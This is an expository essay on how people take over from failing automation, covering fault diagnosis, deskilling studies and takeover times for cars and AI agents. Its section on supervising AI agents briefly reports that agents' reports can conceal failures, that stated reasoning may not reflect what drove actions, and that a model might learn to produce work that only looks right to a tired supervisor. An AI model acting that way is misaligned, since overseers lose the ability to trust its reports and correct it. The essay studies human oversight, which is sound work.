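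In *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026) studied a team of people and an AI system that schedules road maintenance. They found that the AI performs physical and generalised functions, through which it affects the values the whole system serves, so it does not belong at the level of physical form with ordinary tools. People then need new tasks, such as a highway engineer confirming the AI's schedule. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) uses five levels to map how children interact with voice assistants and similar programs.

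These studies describe an AI model's place in a larger system, which is useful for deciding who should oversee it, but they don't provide a hierarchy of the model's own workings. *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis* represents a camera and its automated components as separate systems. An AI model could have its own hierarchy in the same way, but the middle levels would be mostly empty.

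### Missing design reasons

The designers of a language model choose how many layers it has and how the layers connect, and can usually explain why, but nobody chooses the values of its billions of parameters. The model has a purpose at the top of the hierarchy and arithmetic at the bottom, but no designer assigned one group of parameters to handle dates and another to handle grammar.

Rasmussen accepted that reasons can come from selection, including natural selection, as well as from deliberate design. In that sense, a parameter has its value because changes in that direction lowered the loss during training. But the same is true of every parameter, so we can't use this reason to work out what a particular one is for.

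Researchers can still study a trained model and discover what some of its parts do, much as physiologists discovered what the kidneys do, and this can help with diagnosis. But physiologists can compare a sick person's kidneys with those of many healthy people, while researchers often have no healthy copy of the model. If part of a model responds strangely to a new kind of question, researchers may be able to describe the response in detail without knowing whether it is a malfunction. They can judge the final answer against the model's purpose, but have little to judge the intermediate steps against.

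The training system is easier to understand than the model it produces because people designed it. In the example of the short messages, every step had an intelligible reason. That advantage shrinks when AI agents write the training software. People can still read the code's structure, but they may have no record of the reasons for it. Suppose an agent wrote the program that averages the ten processors equally. The agent may have assumed that every processor would always have the same number of tokens, or it may have given short messages extra weight on purpose. The code would be identical in both cases, but only the first would be a fault.

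Human programmers leave out their reasons too, and they forget them or change jobs. With agents, part of the problem is quantity, since they can produce code much faster than people can ask about it. The problem can also extend to the running system. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that agents based on language models generate courses of action that did not exist before somebody gave the agents a goal. If an agent managing a training run changes a setting overnight, the original design documents will not explain the change, however complete they are.

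Developers can require people and agents to write down their reasons. *Rasmussen's legacy* (2017) describes using the abstraction hierarchy to organise engineering specifications, especially system requirements. Such a specification can link each component to its function and the assumptions it depends on. An agent's stated reason could be wrong or incomplete, so someone would have to check it against the code and its behaviour. Even so, a one-line note that the averaging program assumes equal numbers of tokens would have given the researcher something to test as soon as the loss jumped.

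## How people find new faults, and whether deeper knowledge helps

People can often find a fault with much less knowledge than the abstraction hierarchy describes. Someone whose lamp has gone out tries a new bulb and then another socket, without thinking about how electricity works. This challenges premise 2, that people need a system model to reason about a novel failure. Psychologists have tested the premise by teaching groups of people different things about the same machine and then making it fail. Their results conflict, partly because different ways of searching for a fault need different knowledge.

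### Matching, halving and testing a hypothesis

The quickest way to diagnose a fault is to match its symptoms to a known one. A mechanic who hears a certain grinding noise replaces the brake pads. The mechanic needs to remember that worn pads make that noise, but not why they make it. This method can't identify a new fault, and it may lead to a wrong diagnosis if the symptoms resemble those of a known fault.

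People can also trace a path through the system, checking at each point whether things are still as they should be. Suppose 16 sections of pipe carry water down a street, with a tap at the end of each section. One section is blocked, so the taps before the blockage run and the taps after it are dry. An engineer could start at the top of the street and try each tap in turn. If every section is equally likely to be blocked, this takes 8.4 checks on average and 15 at most.

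The engineer needs fewer checks if each one halves the part of the path that could contain the blockage. The engineer first tries the tap at the end of section 8. If it runs, the blockage is in sections 9 to 16, and if it is dry, the blockage is in sections 1 to 8. The next three checks cut the eight remaining sections to four, then two, then one, so the engineer always finishes in four checks. A path with *n* sections takes log₂ *n* checks, rounded up, so a thousand sections would take ten.

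A method that needs fewer checks may still take more time. If walking to the next tap takes one minute, but finding the right tap on a map takes five, then halving takes 20 minutes and trying each tap in turn takes about eight. An engineer who knows the history can do better than either method. If nine out of ten past blockages were in section 3, an engineer who checks it first, and halves the rest only if it is clear, needs about 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 checks on average.

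To search by halving, the engineer must know the order of the parts and what a good reading looks like at each point, but doesn't need a theory of how water flows. A mistake about either the order or the readings can ruin the search. Suppose section 5 is blocked, but the tap after section 8 still runs for a few seconds on water left in the pipe. The engineer moves on to the second half of the street, finds the taps after sections 12, 10 and 9 all dry, and digs up section 9, which is fine. Or suppose the pipes form a closed loop, as in central heating. A blockage anywhere then stops the flow everywhere, so every check fails and the engineer blames section 1.

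In the earlier example of the short messages, halving would have worked only for a researcher who knew that every token should count equally.

The third way is to form a hypothesis and test what it predicts. If a section of pipe has cracked, the taps beyond it should run weakly and the ground nearby should be wet. If the ground is dry, the engineer looks for another explanation. This method needs the most knowledge, because the engineer must work out the effects of a fault they may never have seen. Diagnosis requires reasoning backward from effects to causes, but someone with a hypothesis can assume a cause and reason forward from it. Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues point out in *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance* that people find reasoning forward easier.

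### What skilled troubleshooters do

In 1974 Rasmussen and Jensen published a study of electronics technicians who talked aloud as they repaired instruments. The technicians often made many simple checks, asking at each point only whether the signal was good or bad, rather than deducing the fault from a few well-chosen measurements as an engineer might have expected. A check with a meter takes seconds and leaves little to remember, so making many of them may have been sensible. A technician at a workbench can also recover from a wrong guess, which an operator of a running plant often cannot.

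Having people talk aloud as they look for a fault may make their search seem more orderly than it is. *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* (1975) warns that the method biases any description of problem solving, because people have to report information one item at a time even if they took in several at once. Still, other research also suggests that skilled people can carry methods from one machine to another. *Training diagnostic skills for nuclear power plants* cites studies of production and transport industries showing that highly skilled troubleshooters can develop effective general-purpose search strategies.

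Observing experts cannot show how much their models of a system help them find faults, because experts also have other knowledge that could help. In *Problem Solving in a Natural Task as a Function of Experience*, Lancaster and Kolodner found that as student mechanics gained experience, they learned more about which symptoms went with which failures, and developed fuller causal models of the car and much better general troubleshooting procedures. Any of these changes could explain why they found more faults. To separate the effects, researchers have to give people one kind of knowledge without the others.

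### Learning a device with and without a model

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to use a small control panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash. Half of the participants first learned a made-up account of what was inside. They were told that the panel fired the phasers, or energy weapons, of the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to a booster and then to two accumulators, which stored it. The selector chose an accumulator, and a button released its energy to the phasers. The other half learned nothing about the inside. Both groups then learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

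The group with the model learned each procedure 28% faster on average. A week later, they chose a correct procedure 78% of the time, compared with 71% for the other group. Some of the taught procedures contained needless steps, and the model group skipped these 48% of the time when they could, compared with 16% for the other group. But the model took 19 minutes to learn and saved less than 13 minutes of training on the procedures.

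Most people in both groups mishandled one malfunction. The phasers were dead, but a light showed that the main accumulator was working, so there was no point in trying the other accumulator. About 80% of the model group tried it anyway, as did 90% of the other group. They seem to have turned the separate procedures into a single rule, to try the second accumulator whenever the first one fails. The model group had learned enough to see that the rule was wrong here, but they still followed it. They were also more likely than the other group to give up without pressing the firing button, having wrongly concluded that the device could not work. Kieras and Bovair took this as a sign that a model can make some parts of performance worse.

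Their second experiment is closer to testing a novel failure, because nobody taught the participants any procedures. Ten students had to work out how to make the light flash, first with the device working and then with various parts broken. Five had learned the model and could see a diagram of it on the wall. With the device working, they made the light flash in an average of 7.4 actions, and the minimum for the accumulator they chose was seven. Four of the five students without the model began with the other accumulator and took 26 actions, although five would have been enough. In the first round of malfunctions, the students with the model needed 9.2 actions per fault and the others needed 23.1.

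The students without the model eventually worked out equally good procedures by trial and error. By their third round, they needed no more actions than the model group had needed in its second. Along the way, some decided that the device was random, that it would never work twice in a row, or that the experimenters were tricking them. Trial and error was a reasonable method because pressing the wrong button did no harm, but in a chemical plant, the 14 extra actions per fault could have done serious damage.

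The model that helped participants so much was very shallow. It covered what each part was for and what it was connected to, but not how a booster or an accumulator works. Kieras adds in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that the science-fiction story was unimportant. Kieras and Bovair concluded that even superficial knowledge of how a device works is useful when a person can infer from it what to do. They gave the telephone as a case where knowing how the device works is useless, since people can make calls without knowing what happens in the exchange.

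The students did not need to locate the fault precisely to choose the right response. Those with the model often said that the main accumulator was not getting power from the booster, when the accumulator itself had failed. Either fault called for switching to the other accumulator.

The experiment was small, the device was simple, and the diagram was complete and correct. Every malfunction was a failure of one or two parts shown in the diagram. The results are good evidence that a model helps when a familiar structure breaks in an unfamiliar way, but they provide little evidence about failures in which the diagram itself is wrong.

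### Theory, rules and practice

Teaching theory has helped less in experiments on larger systems. In 1977 Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan compared three ways of training people to diagnose faults from the control panel of a simulated chemical plant. One group only practised, one learned how the plant worked, and one learned diagnostic rules. The groups did about equally well on faults they had practised. On new faults, the people who had learned rules did best, and learning how the plant worked gave no clear advantage over practice alone.

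Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, found a similar result for teaching theory. They used PLANT, a simulation in which fluid flows through tanks joined by valves. Everyone received basic instructions. One group also received operating procedures, another principles about how the parts of the process affect each other over time, and a third both. Participants had to keep up production while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures. The extra instruction made no difference to how much they produced or how well they diagnosed the unfamiliar failures, but the groups with procedures controlled the system more steadily.

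Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because the experiment may have missed a small effect. But a written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things, so the principles had been taught successfully and still had no visible effect. In a review of troubleshooting research published the same year, the two researchers concluded that teaching theory alone is not an effective way to produce good troubleshooters, and that people need guidance in how to use it.

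Diagnostic rules did better again in an experiment by Sauer and colleagues, who trained 39 apprentice operators from Swiss chemical companies for about four hours on a simulation of a spacecraft's air supply. All the apprentices learned standard procedures for five faults. For 25 minutes of that time, 19 of them learned six general rules for finding faults and controlling the system, while the rest heard about how the European space programme recruits astronauts. A rule of this kind might tell people to compare the current state with the target state. In a 70-minute test a week later, the apprentices who had learned the rules were better at diagnosis, but they were also more tired and did worse on secondary tasks, such as acknowledging alarms.

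For *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues trained 40 technical students on the same simulation and tested them immediately, two weeks and six weeks after training. One group repeatedly drilled the steps for five faults. Another practised the whole task while shifting their attention between controlling the system and diagnosing faults. The third group did this too, but instructors sometimes froze the simulation and asked them what was happening and what would happen next. The drilled group diagnosed familiar faults best, while the training that included freezes helped with novel ones.

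The students in the third group practised using what they knew about the system, rather than just learning more facts about it. They predicted its next state from its present one and then found out whether they were right. They also practised shifting attention, so the freezes may not explain the whole result, but it fits an argument Bainbridge made in 1983. She expected people taught a theory in a classroom without practical exercises to understand little of it, because they would have nothing to connect it to. She also expected them to fail to recall it at the right moment, because they had never had to retrieve it as part of the job.

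### Knowing a theory and having a usable model

These results conflict less if knowing a theory is different from having a usable model. Knowing the theory lets a person answer questions about the system, while a usable model lets them look at the readings, work out how a suspected fault would change them, and choose the next check. The participants in the PLANT experiment knew enough to pass a written test, but that knowledge did not help them with unfamiliar failures. The students with the phaser diagram could connect each box on it to a switch or a light in front of them, and they needed hardly any reasoning to get from what they knew to what they had to do.

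The phaser panel also had few parts, and the students could stop to think, whereas PLANT kept running. Someone who has to keep up production has less time to reason from principles, even if they understand them well. Some people in the PLANT experiment may therefore have had a usable model but too little time to use it.

Even when rules succeed, people need some knowledge of the system to use them. A rule to compare the current state with the target state is useless to someone who doesn't know the target state. The apprentices in the spacecraft experiment had learned the layout of the system and practised on it before the rules could help them. Their understanding was still patchy, with scores ranging from 2.5 to 16.5 out of 21 on a test of how the parts of the system affect each other.

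A model also helps people judge whether a repair worked. *Sample records for troubleshooting*, a collection of research summaries, describes interviews from 2016 in which pairs of physics students thought aloud as they tried to repair a faulty circuit. Their models of the circuit and its parts were crucial for evaluating the repairs, but important in only some of their strategies for finding the fault. Someone who swaps parts until the symptom disappears may have only hidden the fault, and needs to know what else should have changed to tell whether it is fixed.

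### How new the faults were

All of these experiments used faults that somebody had designed. Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen (1981), in *Notes on human performance analysis*, consider simulators convenient because the experimenter knows the disturbance in advance and can prepare to observe it. But the faults were therefore new only to the people taking the test. Bainbridge wrote, "Unknown faults cannot be simulated." She added that learning to recognise known faults does not prepare people for unknown ones, and that trainers can at best give practice in solving problems with the information available.

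Some of the test faults were barely new to the participants. Burkolter and colleagues gave their students a manual that described the symptoms and remedies of 16 faults, although the students practised only five. A fault can therefore be new to a person who has never practised it, even though a procedure for it already exists.

The spacecraft experiment also included harder faults, which the apprentices could not repair and which disabled the control they most needed. If the cabin was overheating and they couldn't switch on the cooler, they had to let in more cold nitrogen. Halving would not lead them to that answer. They had to know that the nitrogen was cold, as well as what it was normally for, and see that it could replace the cooler. Rasmussen and Lind recommended this kind of substitution.

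Halving and similar rules are most reliable when the map of the system is right and the readings can be trusted. Both are more doubtful in a failure the designers did not foresee, because the designers drew the map and chose where to put the instruments. The engineer who dug up section 9 could keep halving the same stretch of pipe without ever finding the blockage. To find it, they would have to suspect that the water from the tap was left over, which requires knowing something about pipes that is not on the map.

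## How supervising automation erodes the operator's knowledge

People mostly learn about pipes, including the things no map shows, by working on pipes. Premises 3 and 4 of the argument about takeover depend on the same idea, that people build and keep a system model by using it and that supervising automation removes much of that use. Both premises draw heavily on the work of Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. In 1983 she drew on earlier research into process plants and aircraft but reported no experiment of her own, so later researchers have had to test much of what she argued.

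Her argument contains several separate mechanisms:

- People have trouble recalling knowledge that they seldom use.
- They gain usable knowledge only by acting on a system and seeing the results.
- They need time to build up a picture of what the system is doing now.
- They cannot keep watching closely for something that almost never happens.
- Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it.

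These mechanisms can leave operators unprepared in three ways. Operators can lose skills they once had, never develop skills because they have only ever supervised, or be highly skilled but not know the system's present state. For example, a captain who returns from a rest break to find alarms sounding doesn't know what has happened in the last hour, even though their skills are intact. Slides hosted by NASA divide the causes of some cockpit accidents in nearly the same way, into lost awareness, atrophied skills and general skills that pilots never really learned.

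### Skills that decay

Bainbridge compared an operator's unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She expected physical skills to fade too. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After a long time only monitoring, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

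In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested both kinds of skill in 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They first asked the pilots to fly by hand. All 16 had practised this thoroughly in their early training, but only two still flew at least sometimes without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. The pilots nevertheless flew well. On the way in to the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases with both aids off and in 4 of 48 on autopilot. The researchers found no significant effect of automation in this phase.

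The pilots then had to navigate by older radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill none of them still practised. Nearly all tuned in the beacons correctly, so they remembered how to work the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven were wrong about where a pilot who cannot land must climb away, three descended below the permitted minimum height, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no such errors.

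Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly turning off the system that would have announced the failures. When an altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true height, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. But five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned height. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 diagnosed the problem, but 15 also triggered the warning that the aircraft was close to stalling. Half the pilots triggered it at least four times.

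Pilots' hand-flying skills had therefore held up better than Bainbridge expected, but their thinking skills were about as poor as she feared. The study cannot prove that automation was responsible, because the researchers did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who fly without automation. Pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments at their airlines handled the failures no better than the others. This is evidence against the idea that the skills faded simply from lack of use, although the pilots' practice may have covered only a few familiar failures.

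An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, gives more direct evidence of forgetting. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, while an airline pilot using autopilot can still follow the flight and check the computer's decisions.

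How closely the pilot follows the flight may make a large difference. The experimenters asked the 747 pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who habitually stop following the automation lose their skills faster. But the correlations would also appear if weaker pilots were more prone to daydreaming. If the researchers are right, premise 4 depends on how people supervise as well as on how much they automate.

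### Deskilling in colonoscopy

A more recent test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

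The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The centres' workload also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested this heavier workload as another possible explanation. Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, although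 that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either the software made up for only part of a loss of skill, or something else had lowered detection on all days.

A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), did not find the effect. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences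 between patients this was not a significant change from their rate before AI.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The drop in Poland may therefore have been temporary. If people recover as soon as the software is gone, they had probably been looking less carefully rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians had little to lose because they had never relied on the software, which did not help them find more polyps.

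Spotting a polyp is also very different from diagnosing a novel failure, because the doctor is looking for a familiar kind of object. Even clear evidence that doctors lost skill at this task would show only that supervising automation can weaken a practised ability to recognise familiar things.

### Skills that never form

Bainbridge worried about future operators who would never learn manual skills. Former manual operators ran the automated plants of her time, and some people were concerned that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. An automated plant can therefore seem safe for years because its supervisors learned their work before the automation arrived. The 747 pilots likewise had all once had considerable practice in navigating by radio beacon, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce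 that early training.

People learn how a system behaves by acting on it and finding out whether they were right. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had to learn Trio while completing two tasks in up to 35 minutes. One task was to write a timer that counts the seconds while other parts of a program run. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, worked with an AI chat assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

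The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could have been due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more errors and had to fix them. Those programmers ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors involved ideas specific to Trio.

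Within the AI group, scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns:

| How the programmers used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
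| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest of the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven programmers who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI. Those who had the AI do their debugging scored lowest and took longest. Programmers who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so effort helped only when it went into understanding.

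The patterns are weaker evidence than the main result, because some of the groups were tiny and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment measured what people learned in an hour, not how a programmer's skills develop over years. Shen and Tamkin expect a bigger loss with AI agents, which leave people even less to do, but they did not test this.

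Other research suggests that the effect depends on what the AI replaces. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to contests that ban AI. The patterns were consistent with people getting into these contests if they use AI to support their practice, but not if they use it instead of practising. In medicine, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that learning with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, though they studied only six endoscopists. A trainee whose software marks a polyp still sees the polyp and has to decide what it is, while a programmer who pastes in an answer may not read it.

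In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9% described using AI to do work that had previously been beyond their reach, and developers reported learning new skills along the way. The survey did not test what the developers could do without AI, so it does not show whether they could take over when the AI fails.

If skills are failing to form, employers may not notice for some time. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a "skill pipeline problem", in which AI reduces both the number of junior programmers and what each one learns. Employers would not expect a junior programmer whose learning suffered in 2025 to do senior work until 2030 to 2035. This forecast assumes that employers will still need people for that work. Until then, companies can rely on senior staff who learned to program without AI, as the plants Bainbridge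 described relied on their former manual operators.

### Ignorance of the present state

Skill is of limited use to someone who does not know what the system has been doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Besides the current readings, an operator who is running a plant keeps in mind what they have recently done, what they expect to happen next and what they will do about it. An operator who turned up the heat ten minutes ago expects the temperature to rise, but someone who has just taken over has to work out whether the rise is a fault.

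People are bad at the constant watching that should preserve an operator's knowledge. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore use alarms, but somebody still has to notice if an alarm stops working. Some managers made operators write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

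The 747 pilots' reports partly support this. They reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Even on autopilot, they were usually thinking about the flight. But they may have been more attentive than on a long night flight, because they knew that researchers were watching and someone asked about their thoughts every couple of minutes.

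Designers often give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more information, and do so faster, than a person can. Even an attentive supervisor then cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable overall.

An automated process can seem to be running acceptably while a fault is growing. Suppose an automatic controller keeps a tank full by adjusting an inlet valve. The plant draws 10 litres a minute from the tank, and the valve can supply up to 20. A leak starts and grows by one litre a minute every hour. The controller opens the valve further to compensate, which keeps the tank full for ten hours. By then the valve is fully open and the tank is leaking as much water as the plant uses. The level then begins to fall, and the gauge shows the supervisor the first sign of trouble. An operator working the valve by hand would have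 had to keep opening it, and would probably have wondered why.

Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously and monitor the quantities they control for unusual changes. Some experimental evidence supports her concern. In a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge, Barry Strauch, a retired accident investigator, describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automatic one. Those controlling by hand may have felt the system respond differently to their actions, or they may simply have been paying more attention.

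Leaving people part of the task may help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment on simulated air combat in which the computer found and identified targets but the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this arrangement than under full automation.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

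If these mechanisms are strong, people should cope worse with a failure when the automation has been doing more of the work. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) tested this by combining the results of 18 experiments. It compared degrees of automation, which depend on how much of the work the machine does and at which stage. For example, a machine that decides and acts has a higher degree of automation than one that only helps a person assess the situation.

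They found that a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced people's workload, but worsened performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder, and attribute it to people losing track of the situation, the third of the losses above.

More automation can still be safer despite this effect. Suppose it prevents one small error in every 100 hours of normal running, but adds damage equal to 50 small errors whenever it fails. It does more good than harm if failures are more than 5,000 hours apart on average. But if a single failure could destroy the plant, preventing small errors may never make up for that risk.

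Automation can also help during an emergency if something other than the automation has failed. Bainbridge cited an experiment by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported planning more during an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was on, presumably because it freed them to think. They reported planning less in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, which the autopilot could handle itself.

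In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) questioned whether the lumberjack effect applies to real control rooms. They had expert operators perform realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. They consider the previous evidence weak for complex work. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so results from one may not carry over to the other.

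Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation's design, the measurements and the results all limited what Jamieson and Skraaning could conclude. The dispute remains open. It mainly concerns what people know about the present situation, because a simulator session is too short for a professional's skills to decay. An operator who does well in such a test could still lose those skills over ten years of quiet shifts.

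### Supervising AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI weakens the critical thinking and knowledge that a supervisor needs. They argue that current ways of building and deploying agents make this worse. Theirs is a position paper based on other people's studies, which measured several different things.

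Some of the cited research looked at how people check an AI's work. Experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In Rasmussen's terms, they treated a passed test as a sign, which misleads them when the test is faulty. Other studies found that people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as evidence that an answer was accurate. These findings show that people take shortcuts when checking, but not that supervising AI made them worse at it.

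The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it is unclear what this means for someone looking for a fault in software. They also cite developers who describe supervising agents as babysitting. A direct test would follow two similar groups for several months, one supervising agents and the other doing the work themselves. Both groups would then try to diagnose the same unfamiliar failures without agents.

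A plant operator struggles to pay attention because almost nothing happens on the screen, while an agent produces plans, reasoning and code faster than its supervisor can read them. Many agents also stop to ask for permission, and after approving dozens of harmless requests, people begin to approve them without reading. Developers often train models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a model trained on careless approvals might learn to produce work that looks right to a tired supervisor, though they have not measured this.

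Unlike the controller on a tank, an agent can explain what it is doing. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked for explanations learned more than those who only took the code. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that agents' reports can conceal failures. A supervisor who learns about a system only from the agent's account may form a system model that contains the agent's mistakes.

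## Whether people can take over in the time available

Even an operator with an accurate system model needs time to use it. The time budget for a takeover runs from the first usable sign of a failure to the harm that the failure will cause. People can prevent the harm only if

detection time + grasping time + diagnosis time + action time < time budget.

Automation affects every term on the left:

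- Detection lasts until somebody notices the sign. A good alarm can cut this to seconds, but a person watching a quiet screen may take much longer than one who is working the controls.
- Grasping the situation means finding out what state the system is in and what the automation has been doing. A manual operator mostly knows this already. A supervisor may have to start from nothing, and Bainbridge pointed out that one who must act quickly can do so only on minimal information.
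- Diagnosis takes longest in a novel failure, and longer still if the operator is out of practice.
- Action includes the time the system takes to respond. A loaded ship travels a long way after its engines stop. Automation can carry out a command quickly, but the operator may first have to work out how to override it.

Automation can also shorten the time budget by hiding the first sign of a fault. In the earlier example of the leaking tank, the controller kept the tank full for ten hours by opening the inlet valve. After that, the leak exceeded the inflow by an amount that grew by one litre a minute every hour, so the tank lost 30*t*² litres in the next *t* hours. If the plant can tolerate a loss of 480 litres, an operator who sees the level start to fall has four hours. An alarm set to sound when the inlet flow passed 15 litres a minute would have given the operator nine hours.

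If an operator can stabilise the system before diagnosing the fault, then in the time available they need only a rough guess at what is wrong. They may then have hours or days to find the cause.

### Seconds: taking back control of a car

Some cars can drive themselves on certain roads while the person at the wheel does something else. When the automation reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, and the driver must resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long this takes, with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. Their 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

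Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer on average if they had been using a handheld device. They were a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so people who have never had to take over may be slower than the averages suggest. Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a larger time budget. They evidently don't always respond as fast as they can, so a long takeover time doesn't prove that the driver needed that long.

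The average takeover time is a poor basis for a time budget. In a talk on their results, Martens and Zhang (*Transition from automated to manual driving*, 2020) warned that some people take much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from these outliers. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 50 would still not have responded after 7 seconds. If drivers have 7 seconds in total and need 2 of them to steer around the obstacle, they must respond within 5, and about one in 11 would be too late.

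Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations of 5 to 15 seconds, and evidence that 7 may be too few for many drivers. Mercedes-Benz allows 10 seconds. But drivers may ignore a very early request because it can seem like a false alarm.

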